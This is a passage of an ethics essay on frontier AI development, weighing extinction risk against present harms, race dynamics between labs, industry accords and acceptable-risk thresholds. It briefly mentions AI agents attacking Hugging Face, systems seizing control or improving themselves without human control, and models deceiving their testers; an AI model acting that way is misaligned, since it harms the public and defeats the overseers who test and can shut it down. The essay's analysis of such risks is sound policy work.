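If the numbers are this weak, perhaps we should stop talking about catastrophe and deal with the harm AI does now. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) recall a Buddhist story about a hare that is hit by a falling fruit, decides the world is ending and starts a stampede. They think fear of extinction draws attention away from present problems, such as GPT-4 giving different diagnoses in one study depending on a patient's race or gender. They also see a conflict of interest when the companies that profit from AI lead the debate about its ethics.

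Jecker and colleagues still take extinction seriously but want AI compared with other threats. They assume dangers such as nuclear war and climate change are at least as likely as AI to threaten humanity's existence. The tournament's superforecasters would partly disagree. They thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but AI was roughly ten times as likely to cause extinction.

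Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, more harshly accuses AI companies of exaggerating future dangers so that present ones look small and only the companies seem able to control their creations. He contrasts this with tobacco companies in the 1950s, which avoided regulation by asking for more research into whether smoking was harmful. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives signed a letter calling for a pause in developing new language models, but according to Kayser-Bril none of them paused. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated the industry's warning about extinction, and she later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

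This order of events does not show that the warning caused the weakening. The final Act also placed extra duties on the developers of the most powerful models, which would be surprising if the warning were a strategy to avoid regulation. Many of the letter's signatories were academics with no AI company to protect.

Lazar points out that whether attention to one problem reduces attention to another is an empirical question. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence about public opinion, but not about regulators with small staffs or companies with fixed safety budgets. If a company moves its only team that tests for racial bias to work on superintelligence, patients may suffer.

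### How present harms could build up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that AI's smaller harms and its existential risks are connected. On her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock that it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. She contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, the more common view, in which the catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control.

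Her example is set in 2035. Fake videos have made people distrust the news, criminals use AI to break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automated trading has made markets unstable. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, nobody believes official instructions, and governments busy with riots at home cannot help one another. Wars follow. No single AI system causes the catastrophe, and none of the earlier harms would have been enough on its own.

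Suppose society fails to recover from an attack only if its backup power, its banks and public trust all fail. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. If AI raises each chance to 10 percent, the combined chance rises a thousandfold, to one in a thousand. A developer that looks only at its own product would miss most of this increase.

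One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is now much more connected, so a crisis spreads everywhere, as Covid-19 did. The pandemic supports her claim about spreading better than her claim about permanence, since most of the world recovered. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She considers the model's complexity an advantage because it makes the model more realistic, but that realism is of little use to a company that cannot tell which harms are bringing society closer to collapse. She acknowledges that researchers still need to test the idea with simulations.

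Her account weakens the claim that we must choose between present and future harms. Better defences against hacking protect hospitals today and make a later collapse less likely, and we can check within months whether they work. But the distraction objection still holds for harms that may never add up to anything larger. If a woman gets the wrong diagnosis because of her race, a company should take her complaint seriously whether or not her case weakens civilisation.

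### Duties that survive uncertainty

Some duties make sense even if we have little idea how likely a catastrophe is. One is to investigate. Suppose a model may contain a flaw that would do $10 billion of damage to other people. The company can delay the release and fix the flaw for $200 million, or first spend $10 million on a test that reliably shows whether the flaw is there. If the chance of a flaw is 3 percent, the expected costs are:

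- $300 million if it releases the model untested (0.03 × $10 billion);
- $200 million if it delays without testing;
- $16 million if it tests first and delays only if it finds the flaw ($10 million + 0.03 × $200 million).

If the chance is only 0.38 percent, releasing the model untested costs an expected $38 million, while testing it first costs about $11 million. Testing is the cheapest option for any chance between about 0.1 and 95 percent. People who disagree as much as the tournament's experts and superforecasters did can therefore agree to test the model first. They may still disagree about what to do if the test finds something that isn't clearly a flaw.

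Tests miss things, so developers must also monitor their models after release. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on AI milestones six months to two years away, since nobody can learn from past mistakes about an event that has never happened. A developer could do the same for its own releases by writing down before launch how often it expects criminals to misuse the model, and later publishing how often they did. Such forecasts are also becoming cheaper. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) found that several models were about as accurate as superforecasters on its benchmark.

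Disclosure matters because developers can see further ahead than everyone else. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that one week before the proof appeared, forecasters were still predicting it for 2035. People outside Anthropic had not seen the unreleased model that helped find the proof. If a company keeps such a model secret, it cannot fairly say that society should have foreseen the consequences.

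The remaining duty is to keep choices reversible, as Collingridge recommended. A company can release a model to a few customers first and run it on its own computers, so that the model can be withdrawn. A police force that uses AI can keep training officers in case it has to switch the system off. Kasirzadeh would avoid connecting all essential services to a single superintelligent system. These precautions cost money, and the last may make services less efficient. Delaying a release can also do irreversible harm, because patients whom the model could have helped may die in the meantime, but a company can often give doctors early access while keeping the power to withdraw the model.

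## Whether competition excuses a developer

A company may agree that it ought to test its models and wait when it finds a danger, but still think that waiting is pointless while its rivals carry on. "If we don't build it, someone worse will" is a common defence of working on frontier AI. People use it to make at least three different claims:

- Our leaving would make no difference, because a rival would soon build the same system.
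- Our taking part makes everyone safer, because we are more careful than whoever would replace us.
- Holding back would ruin us and help nobody.

A company cannot consistently claim both that leaving would change nothing and that its presence makes the world safer. The claim that doing the right thing would ruin the company is a separate one, because it concerns harm to the company itself.

### Making no difference

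The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In his best-known example, a hundred villagers each have a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch, and a hundred armed bandits each steal one bowl. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit says he has harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry.

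Glover argues that if it takes a hundred acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. By the same reasoning, an engineer who does a thousandth of the work on a dangerous model cannot treat her share as zero. Glover does not extend this to harms that happen only at a threshold. For example, one more vote for a candidate who is already thousands ahead does not change the result of an election.

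His answer does not help if another bandit is waiting to take whatever beans the first one leaves, because the villagers then lose the same amount either way. Glover thought this version of the excuse sometimes succeeds, but that people overlook side effects, such as the example a refusal sets for others. He was also uneasy about Alexander Solzhenitsyn's advice to let lies come into the world, "only not through me", because it can put a person's own moral purity ahead of the victims.

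Rivals rarely replace a company completely. Suppose a company that does a fifth of all frontier research shuts down, and rivals take on four-fifths of its staff and chips. The field loses 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, of its effort. If progress is proportional to effort, work that would have taken 24 months takes 25. If a year of extra safety work would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the extra month would save nearly 7 million lives in expectation, before subtracting the people who would die because cures arrived later.

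British slave traders used the same excuse, telling Parliament that France would take over the trade if Britain gave it up. In 1792 the prime minister, William Pitt, asked how the trade could ever end if every country waited for the others to stop. After Britain banned it in 1807, Portuguese and Spanish ships went on carrying enslaved people to Brazil and Cuba for decades, so the traders were partly right that others would replace them. But Britain could hardly have pressed other countries to sign treaties against the trade while its own merchants still took part in it.

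### Five labs

The claim that taking part makes everyone safer is harder to answer. Suppose five labs are building superintelligence, and the risk that it kills everyone is 10 percent. If any one lab leaves, the risk rises to 10.5 percent, because the others lose the safety research it shared. If all five stop, the risk falls to 1 percent rather than zero, because someone else might still build it in secret.

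Each lab can defend staying because its presence lowers the risk by half a percentage point, which saves 0.005 × 8 billion = 40 million lives in expectation. But if all five stay, the risk is nine points higher than if they all stopped, and 0.09 × 8 billion = 720 million more people die in expectation. Each lab's arithmetic is right, but each has considered only its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what would exist if it did not act. That figure is negative for every lab.

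Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. That explains what is wrong with the labs' behaviour, but it does not imply that any one of them should leave, which would raise the risk to 10.5 percent. Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) is more useful. Regan held that each person should find out who else is willing to cooperate and then do their part in the best plan open to that group.

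Each of the five labs should therefore publicly offer to stop if the others do, on terms they can all check. If the others refuse, the lab has lost almost nothing by offering. Each lab should also ask governments for rules that bind all five, and should not lobby against such rules or pay others to do so. A lab that fights a law that would slow its rivals down can no longer use competition with them as an excuse.

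Countries with nuclear weapons have accepted a duty of this kind. Few people think that one of them must disarm alone, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires them to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. More than half a century later, they still have thousands of warheads. A conditional duty is easy to profess, so a lab's offer to stop if its rivals do means little unless the lab specifies which rivals, how anyone would check, and when it would act itself.

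Leaving alone could still be right if it might persuade the others. If q is the chance that one lab's departure leads all the rest to stop, leaving lowers the risk when

10.5(1 − q) + 1q < 10,

which is true if q is above about 5.3 percent, or one in 19. Some people think that a leading lab would shock the public and its rivals' staff if it closed a business worth billions because it feared causing extinction. Others expect that the rivals would hire its researchers and carry on. There is no close precedent, so a lab should not be very sure that the chance is below one in 19.

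Labs also have reason to doubt their own figures. Many people think their own company is the careful one, but if all five labs justify staying in the race by saying they are more careful than their competitors, at least one of them is wrong.

### How a race lowers safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race between teams to be the first to build an AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety level. The fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety level.

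A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows how capable everyone else is, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The team in second place can overtake only by cutting its own safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to it, whereas letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It will therefore let the leader win as long as

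s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can set its safety level as high as Δ/e, capped at 1, without tempting the second team to overtake it. The table shows the chance of disaster at that level.

| Enmity | Lead of 0.05 | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

More teams usually mean a smaller lead. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions. This is a reason to worry about companies publicising their scores on capability tests, but it doesn't justify hiding safety practices,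 since companies must be able to check one another's practices before they can trust an agreement.

These percentages are not forecasts, and real companies may not be in a race with a finish line. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that developers may compete indefinitely to stay ahead. Being first may not be worth much, because a later company can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If so, a company loses less by waiting than it fears. Askell et al. add that a leader has less reason to trade safety for speed when it is far ahead. The racing model gives the same result, but a company that far ahead might also be able to dominate everyone else.

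In the model, enmity toward a rival makes a developer cut precautions whatever the reason for it, but the reason matters morally. An executive may fear a rival's victory because it would cost her shareholders money, or because she thinks the rival would help a dictator rule the world. Only the fear of dictatorship could help to justify the risk to other people.

### What makes cooperation likelier

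Askell and her co-authors, all then at OpenAI, treat responsible development as a problem of collective action. They think many companies would prefer a safer industry but fear being the only one to pay for it. They list five conditions that make cooperation likelier:

- *High Trust*: each company expects the others to cooperate.
- *Shared Upside*: all of them gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- *Low Exposure*: a company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
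- *Low Advantage*: a company gains little by racing while the others are careful.
- *Shared Downside*: all of them lose a lot if everyone races.

An example with two companies shows how the conditions work together. The table gives one company's profit in billions of dollars.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 10 | 0 |
| Company races | 8 | 2 |

If p is the chance that the rival is careful, being careful earns 10p on average and racing earns 8p + 2(1 − p), so being careful earns more when p is above one half. *High Trust* raises p, and each of the other conditions changes one number in the table. For example, if governments bought enough from careful companies to raise their payoff against a racing rival from 0 to 1, being careful would earn more when p was above one third.

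Suppose a company could earn $12 billion by racing while its rival was careful. Racing would then be more profitable no matter how much the companies trusted each other. A $5 billion fine for racing would make being careful more profitable whatever the rival did. So trust is enough to prevent racing in some industries, but others need a law. A company that cannot tell which kind of industry it is in should support the law.

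The paper also recommends joint research on safety, more outside oversight and correcting false beliefs about rivals. Askell and her co-authors warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling. A company that expects its rivals to cheat has less reason to be careful, and its rivals may then expect it to cheat too.

### If restraint would ruin the company

Developers face real pressure to race. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years. Frontier developers have to earn a profit on that spending, and customers can switch to cheaper models whose weights are public.

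Someone can be excused from helping others if it would require a large sacrifice, but this is a weaker excuse for endangering them. English law does not accept duress as a defence to murder, so a man who kills an innocent person because a gang threatened his life is still guilty. Bankruptcy is a much smaller threat than death, since a company's staff can find other jobs and its investors can usually bear the loss. But exposing people to a small risk is much less serious than murder, so fear of bankruptcy might excuse releasing an AI system slightly early, but not taking a serious chance of killing millions.

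The excuse also covers only precautions that would ruin the company. Most companies could survive the cost of monitoring their models or delaying a release by a few weeks. They have also brought some of the pressure on themselves by raising money on the promise that they would stay ahead. Their investors may have less reason to complain about precautions than they think. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". People who buy shares after reading that can hardly object if the company later gives up some profit to avoid such a catastrophe.

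### Amodei's case for staying in the race

Amodei relies mainly on the claim that a careful company makes other companies safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the chance of disaster from building AI depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Anthropic's founders hoped that its existence would lower the total risk.

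Amodei calls the method a "race to the top". Other companies can copy the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and they also compete with it for staff. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. His account is plausible for practices that recruits can see and rivals can adopt without much disadvantage. The method is less likely to work for a long delay, because a rival gains by not copying it.

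Amodei admits "a real tension" in this strategy. A leading company has more influence over its rivals, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Suppose Anthropic's example lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, but its competition brings superintelligence a year closer, and safety work in that year would have lowered the risk by 1.5 points. Anthropic would have raised the risk by half a point, even though every rival had copied its precautions. Amodei thinks the company's record supports the strategy, but nobody has measured how much Anthropic has sped up the field.

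Amodei (2026) concluded that setting an example was not enough, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* he gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face worried him because a more capable group of AI agents with the same faults might have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought every frontier company should behave as if the attack had been its own failure.

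In 2023 he saw little point in a pause, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show many of the faults researchers need to understand, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's September plan was for each company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and for democratic governments to try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its rivals. In November he proposed laws that would include speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without adequate human control. He would have a company do what it can alone and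 seek binding rules for the rest, which is close to what the five labs owe one another.

Amodei still rejects a halt as both infeasible and undesirable. He thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI's benefits are too large to give up, and that developers can build it safely. The point about authoritarian states is a good reason for one country not to stop alone, but it would not apply to a halt that included China and that each side could verify. To oppose that kind of halt, he has to rely on AI's benefits, his confidence in safety, and his doubt that such a halt could ever happen.

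"If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop," Amodei adds about safety. This promise does not follow from the race to the top. A company that looked only at its own effect on the risk would stay even when the risk was high, because lowering it from 60 to 59 percent would save more lives than lowering it from 10 to 9.5 percent. By promising to stop, he accepts that a company must not join some projects even if others go ahead. He does not say how high the risk would have to be for Anthropic to stop.

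### Risks that nobody may impose

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks developers have already reached that point. He left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now runs the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes scenarios of how AI might develop. He told Mills that he does not believe companies can scale AI safely and that they should stop using their vast computing power to improve their models. He also said that the researchers and employees involved in scaling "are doing something wrong". He says many employees at OpenAI and other companies keep asking themselves, "Are we the good guys?", which suggests that they share some of his doubts.

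Kokotajlo and Amodei disagree partly about whether developers can make powerful AI safe, which is a question of fact. But someone could accept all of Amodei's estimates and still think that building it is wrong. If two gangs are planning to kill a man, it is still wrong for a third gang to shoot at him first, even if its guns often jam and he would be more likely to survive. Some acts are wrong even when others are about to do them, and on this view gambling with everyone's lives is one of them.

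A defender of Anthropic would reply that the company is more like a surgeon than a gang, because each lab in the five-lab example lowers everyone's overall risk by staying. But unlike surgeons, the labs have not asked for anyone's permission.

In 1973 Bernard Williams described a case in which most people would set aside the usual prohibition on killing. Jim, a traveller, comes to a town where a captain is about to shoot twenty innocent people. The captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably accept, but did not think this was obvious. Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, the prisoners are begging him to accept, and he had nothing to do with their capture. A frontier developer has a weaker excuse on all three counts. It is guessing what its rivals would do if it held back, most people have not begged it to go ahead, and its own work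 is one reason its rivals are hurrying.

An absolute prohibition could also increase the danger. If the figures in the example are right, a lab that leaves to avoid doing wrong raises everyone's risk from 10 to 10.5 percent, and the people who die as a result might reasonably object that it put its own innocence above their lives. But a lab that stays cannot say it had no choice if it never offered to stop on condition that the others did too. The argument from rivals therefore excuses, at most, a developer that has met its conditional duties.

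### Joining a company despite doubts

People deciding where to work face similar questions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent years studying existential risk from AI at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI safety. In 2025 he announced that he was moving to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. In his essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future at 10 percent or more, and said he thought that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

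Carlsmith joined Anthropic anyway because he thought that the values and habits developers give their models could matter enormously, and that he could help improve Claude's. He was unsure whether Anthropic does more good than harm, but he argued that a person can do good inside an organisation that does more harm than good. On this view, the effect of his own work is what matters.

This distinction is sound. A safety inspector at a badly run chemical plant may save lives even if the plant should close, but he may do more harm than good if his reputation persuades the neighbours not to demand its closure. Someone in Carlsmith's position should compare the job with his best alternative, such as campaigning for an international treaty, and not only with leaving the post to somebody less careful. If worried researchers all conclude that they should take a well-paid job at a leading lab, they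 have some reason to recheck their thinking.

Williams's other well-known example is George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support. He hates chemical weapons, but a laboratory that makes them has offered him a job, and if he refuses, it will hire someone more enthusiastic. Williams objected to the idea that George must obviously accept, because each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do. His objection applies more strongly to an engineer who makes models more powerful than to Carlsmith, whose job is to make Claude behave well, though better behavior also makes a model easier to sell.

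### What companies and governments have agreed

Competition law makes it risky for American companies to agree to release models more slowly. Amodei accepts that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging" and would need government support. A developer that wants a slowdown therefore has a reason to ask for an exemption as well as new rules.

In July 2026, employees wrote in an open letter that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both later endorsed the letter, according to thezvi. This is a step towards a conditional offer, but it only supports tools that would make a slowdown possible and doesn't commit either company to slowing down.

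In September the White House produced an agreement between most of the leading American developers. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord has four layers of controls:

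- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

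The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the text, in which the signatories agree that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. For now the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

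Judged by the five conditions for cooperation, the accord might increase trust a little. But each company's reports go to its own board, so a company cannot easily tell whether its rivals are keeping their word. None of the four layers makes racing less profitable or limits how fast a company may develop AI, and no company promises to slow down if the others do. Amodei wrote that the accord supports steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators, although an outside auditor need not have the employee-like access he proposed.

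A promise without penalties can still create a duty. Each signatory has told the others it will carry out these checks whether or not the law requires them, and the others may rely on that when deciding how much to spend on their own checks. If Google now skipped its outside audit, it could not use the excuse that its main American rivals had never agreed to one.

A wider group met in Paris in November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including those of France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build ways to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. All the signatories promised to share information about serious incidents. The governments also recognised a need for laws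 that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. Like the White House accord, the declaration sets no limit on the pace of development.

The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign in Paris. No Chinese developer has signed either document, although Chinese competition is one of the main reasons American companies give for not slowing down. Amodei welcomed the White House's decision to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But in early October, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reported that the president had turned down calls for closer cooperation, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. American companies cannot negotiate a treaty with China, but they can tell their government that they would accept limits if Chinese companies had to accept them too.

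## How much risk is acceptable and who may decide

Any agreement to limit AI development would have to set a limit on acceptable risk. A company acting alone must also decide how much risk to accept, because testing never brings the risk to zero. A duty to remove all risk would forbid AI altogether, and it would also forbid cars and surgery.

### The Faust parameter

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" in his February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?* as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He admitted that his own might be as high as 2 percent.

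With eight billion people alive, a 2 percent risk of extinction means an expected 160 million deaths. Aaronson's parameter measures one person's willingness to risk everybody's life, whereas the Faust of legend risked only his own soul for knowledge. The reward in Aaronson's definition is also far larger than any one product could offer. Someone who would accept a 2 percent risk for a full explanation of consciousness and the origin of the universe should accept much less for a model that writes slightly better code.

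Some readers took the 2 percent for a forecast. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson pointed out that he had never offered it as one, but he gave about the same probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

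Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If Altman may run a 2 percent risk with GPT-5, he may presumably run it again with GPT-6, and his rivals may do the same with their own models. The chance that at least one of n releases causes a catastrophe is then

1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is 18 percent after 10 releases and 51 percent after 35. At the pace Google DeepMind kept up in autumn 2026, one company would reach 35 releases in about 14 months. To hold the total risk from 35 releases to 2 percent, each would have to stay below about 0.06 percent, or one in 1,700.

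This sum treats the risk from each release as independent. If the 2 percent mostly reflects doubt about whether models of this type are dangerous at all, surviving the first release is evidence that the next similar one is safe, and the total risk grows more slowly. But that evidence is weaker when the next model has new abilities. A limit on the whole industry's risk per year is therefore safer than a limit on each release.

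### The Challenger disaster

Someone also has to measure the risk and compare it with the limit. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) describes how this failed with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after its launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, the elastic seals in the booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had predicted a disaster six months earlier, and the day before the launch they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, but they overruled their engineers after a NASA official said he was "appalled" by the advice.

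NASA's managers told an official inquiry that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure per shuttle flight. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, they put the risk at about 1 in 100. If the managers' figure were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 270 years and expected to lose one. It lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

The managers' target was strict, but it didn't protect the crew, because the people who wanted to launch also decided whether the shuttle met it. An AI company that sets its own risk limit and runs its own tests has the same conflict of interest. It also knows less about how its systems might fail than Thiokol's engineers, who knew which part of the shuttle might fail and why.

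Price thinks AI should be much safer than the shuttle. He suggests commercial aviation as a comparison, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and calls this rate a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. The comparison makes most sense for individuals. A passenger accepts a one-in-10-million risk in return for a journey, and each person on Earth might accept the same risk in return for what a new model offers. But a plane crash leaves the rest of humanity alive. Price's own principle is that the worse a disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can ignore it, which is a reason to set the limit for extinction even lower.

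### Who has to prove what

Price argues that the burden of proof should fall on whoever risks the worse mistake, and he borrows two examples from Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms keep many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is worse than wasting a bed, and criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. For AI, the worse mistake is to dismiss a real danger of extinction. Price was criticising the journal *Nature*, which had called such worries "fearmongering", and his argument shows only that we should take the danger seriously. Häggström goes further and says that developers must show that the risk is small before they release a model. He thinks they have utterly failed to do so.

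This burden might be heavy. Suppose holding back a safe model for six months would lead to 500,000 deaths because cures arrive later, while releasing a dangerous one would kill eight billion people. The second mistake is 16,000 times worse. If six months of testing would reliably reveal the danger, the company should wait unless the chance that the model is dangerous is already below 1 in 16,000. Having found nothing alarming so far is not nearly enough to show that the chance is that low.

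However, a developer may be unable to meet such a burden. Häggström himself argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter. Testers also have to trust that the model isn't deceiving them, which is part of what they are testing. If tests can never show that a powerful model is safe, requiring proof of safety amounts to banning such models.

Aaronson uses nuclear power as an example of the harm that demanding too much safety can do. Campaigners in the 1970s and 1980s helped make it ever more expensive, on the principle that any reactor cheap enough to compete could not yet be safe enough. The world burned more fossil fuel instead, and the climate is warmer as a result. Aaronson is right that refusing a technology can do serious harm, though a reactor accident could never have killed everyone.

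Medicine suggests a more workable rule, which is that a company must show its product is safe before selling it. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence of safety, and she did not have to prove that the drug was harmful. Thalidomide left about 10,000 babies in other countries with severe birth defects, while few American babies were affected.

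Kelsey could reasonably ask for evidence because the drug company could get it from studies. An AI developer can't run a trial of human extinction, but while a model lacks the abilities it would need to cause extinction, the developer can show this. Once a model has those abilities, the developer needs a different kind of evidence, such as an understanding of how the model makes its decisions. If no such evidence exists yet, the burden of proof gives the developer a reason to get it before releasing the model.

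### What safety is worth

Economists usually recommend spending more on safety until another dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of it, then accepting whatever risk remains. They usually don't set an acceptable level of risk in advance.

Jones (2025) begins *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* with Covid-19, noting that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of those at risk. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. If a life is worth $10 million, as American regulators assume, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's annual GDP per head of $85,000.

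How much to spend also depends on what the money can achieve. In his main example, Jones assumes that:

- AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone about ten years from now if nobody spends anything on safety;
- unlimited spending could remove half of this risk;
- spending one full year's GDP would remove half of that half;
- future generations count for nothing.

The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year for ten years. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects this answer.

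| Assumption | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which the starting risk, the effectiveness of spending and other unknowns varied widely. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent, or $850 a year for each American, in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in almost all the rest.

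By Jones's approximation, the first dollar spent in the main example buys about $3 worth of safety. If the starting risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the same dollar buys only 30 cents' worth, so the country should spend nothing. Jones therefore gives little help to people who disagree about whether the risk is 1 percent or a tenth of that. Nobody has measured how much safety a dollar buys, either. Today's safety researchers could not usefully spend 8 percent of American GDP, which is more than $2 trillion a year. But a country can also give up output for the sake of safety, as the United States did during the pandemic, and delaying a profitable AI system is one way to do that.

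Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI, so his model cannot be used to decide whether anyone should. In his main example, a 0.67 percent risk of extinction remains, or about 54 million deaths in expectation. He calls this the best a country can do with its money, but that does not mean anyone may impose it. Because much of the harm would be an externality for AI companies, Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue for safety research.

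### Cost-benefit analysis without longtermism

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about government spending from more cautious assumptions. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for AI (10 percent), nuclear war (5 percent) and engineered pandemics (3 percent), they calculate a risk of at least 17 percent over the next century. For an American alive today, this means about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

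They propose a programme that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade, and they think it would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, so it would save

0.00055 × 330 million = 181,500 American lives

in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. The benefit comes later than the cost, so Shulman and Thornley discount it by 7 percent a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About 80 percent of this goes to Americans who are already alive. With assumptions they find more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

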